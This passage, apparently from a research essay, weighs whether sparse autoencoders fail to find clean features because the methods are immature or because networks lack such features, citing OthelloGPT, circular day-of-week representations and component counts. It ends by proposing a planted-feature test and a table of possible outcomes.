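Several results support the first explanation. Absorption occurs even with two features at right angles, so the sparsity penalty causes it, not the network. In the Mary and John task, newer SAE designs nearly closed a gap that the standard design had left. In OthelloGPT, a probe reads the board almost perfectly, while the best SAE reaches a coverage of 0.52 on the same activations.

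A newer method that splits up a network's weights instead of its activations also gives a more consistent count of components. Shi and colleagues report that it found between 6,500 and 7,000 active components in a small language model, whether they allowed half or four times the usual number. With transcoders, the number of active latents grew with the number allowed. One would expect a count that doesn't depend on the settings if there were a definite set of things to find. But researchers have tried the method only on fairly small models so far, and some removals of supposedly unimportant components still change the output drastically.

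Some evidence also supports the second explanation. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction can capture. In Llama-3.1-8B, five SAE designs all needed many more latents to describe such curved structures than the structures have dimensions. When researchers trained SAEs repeatedly from different starting points, some latents did not reappear, but the groups of directions they lay in did. So the network may contain a definite space of information without any preferred way to divide it into single directions. Shi and colleagues review these findings, which are not conclusive. A similar circle can arise when a network squeezes twelve correlated features, such as the months, into a small space.

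Whether a network has clean features may depend on its training. Cao and colleagues cite work in which a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games instead of random ones sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same position. Such a network may have no consistent representation of the board for an SAE to recover.

A planted test could help distinguish between the two explanations, because the planted features and the network's own features share the same layer, noise and crowding. The experimenter would train several SAEs of different sizes, designs and starting points, and compare how they treat both kinds of feature.

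| Planted features | Latents for the network's own features | What this favors |
|---|---|---|
| missed | differ between SAEs | immature methods, since they fail even where an answer exists; the network may lack clean features as well |
| recovered | differ between SAEs | no clean set of features, or features unlike the planted ones |
| recovered | agree between SAEs | the methods work, and the network has features they can find |
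| missed | agree between SAEs | a shared bias, like the false split that Barnett and colleagues found to be stable |

The second row would be the strongest evidence against clean features, but only if the planted features were hard enough to find. SAEs that recover a strong, common feature with one fixed direction may still miss rare or correlated ones. The experimenter could also plant a circle, using two directions and seven angles, one for each day of the week. If the SAEs broke the planted circle into the same kinds of fragments as the natural one, the fragments would not be evidence that the network lacks structure. The network could have a clean set of features that are not single directions, in which case researchers would need a method for finding groups of directions.
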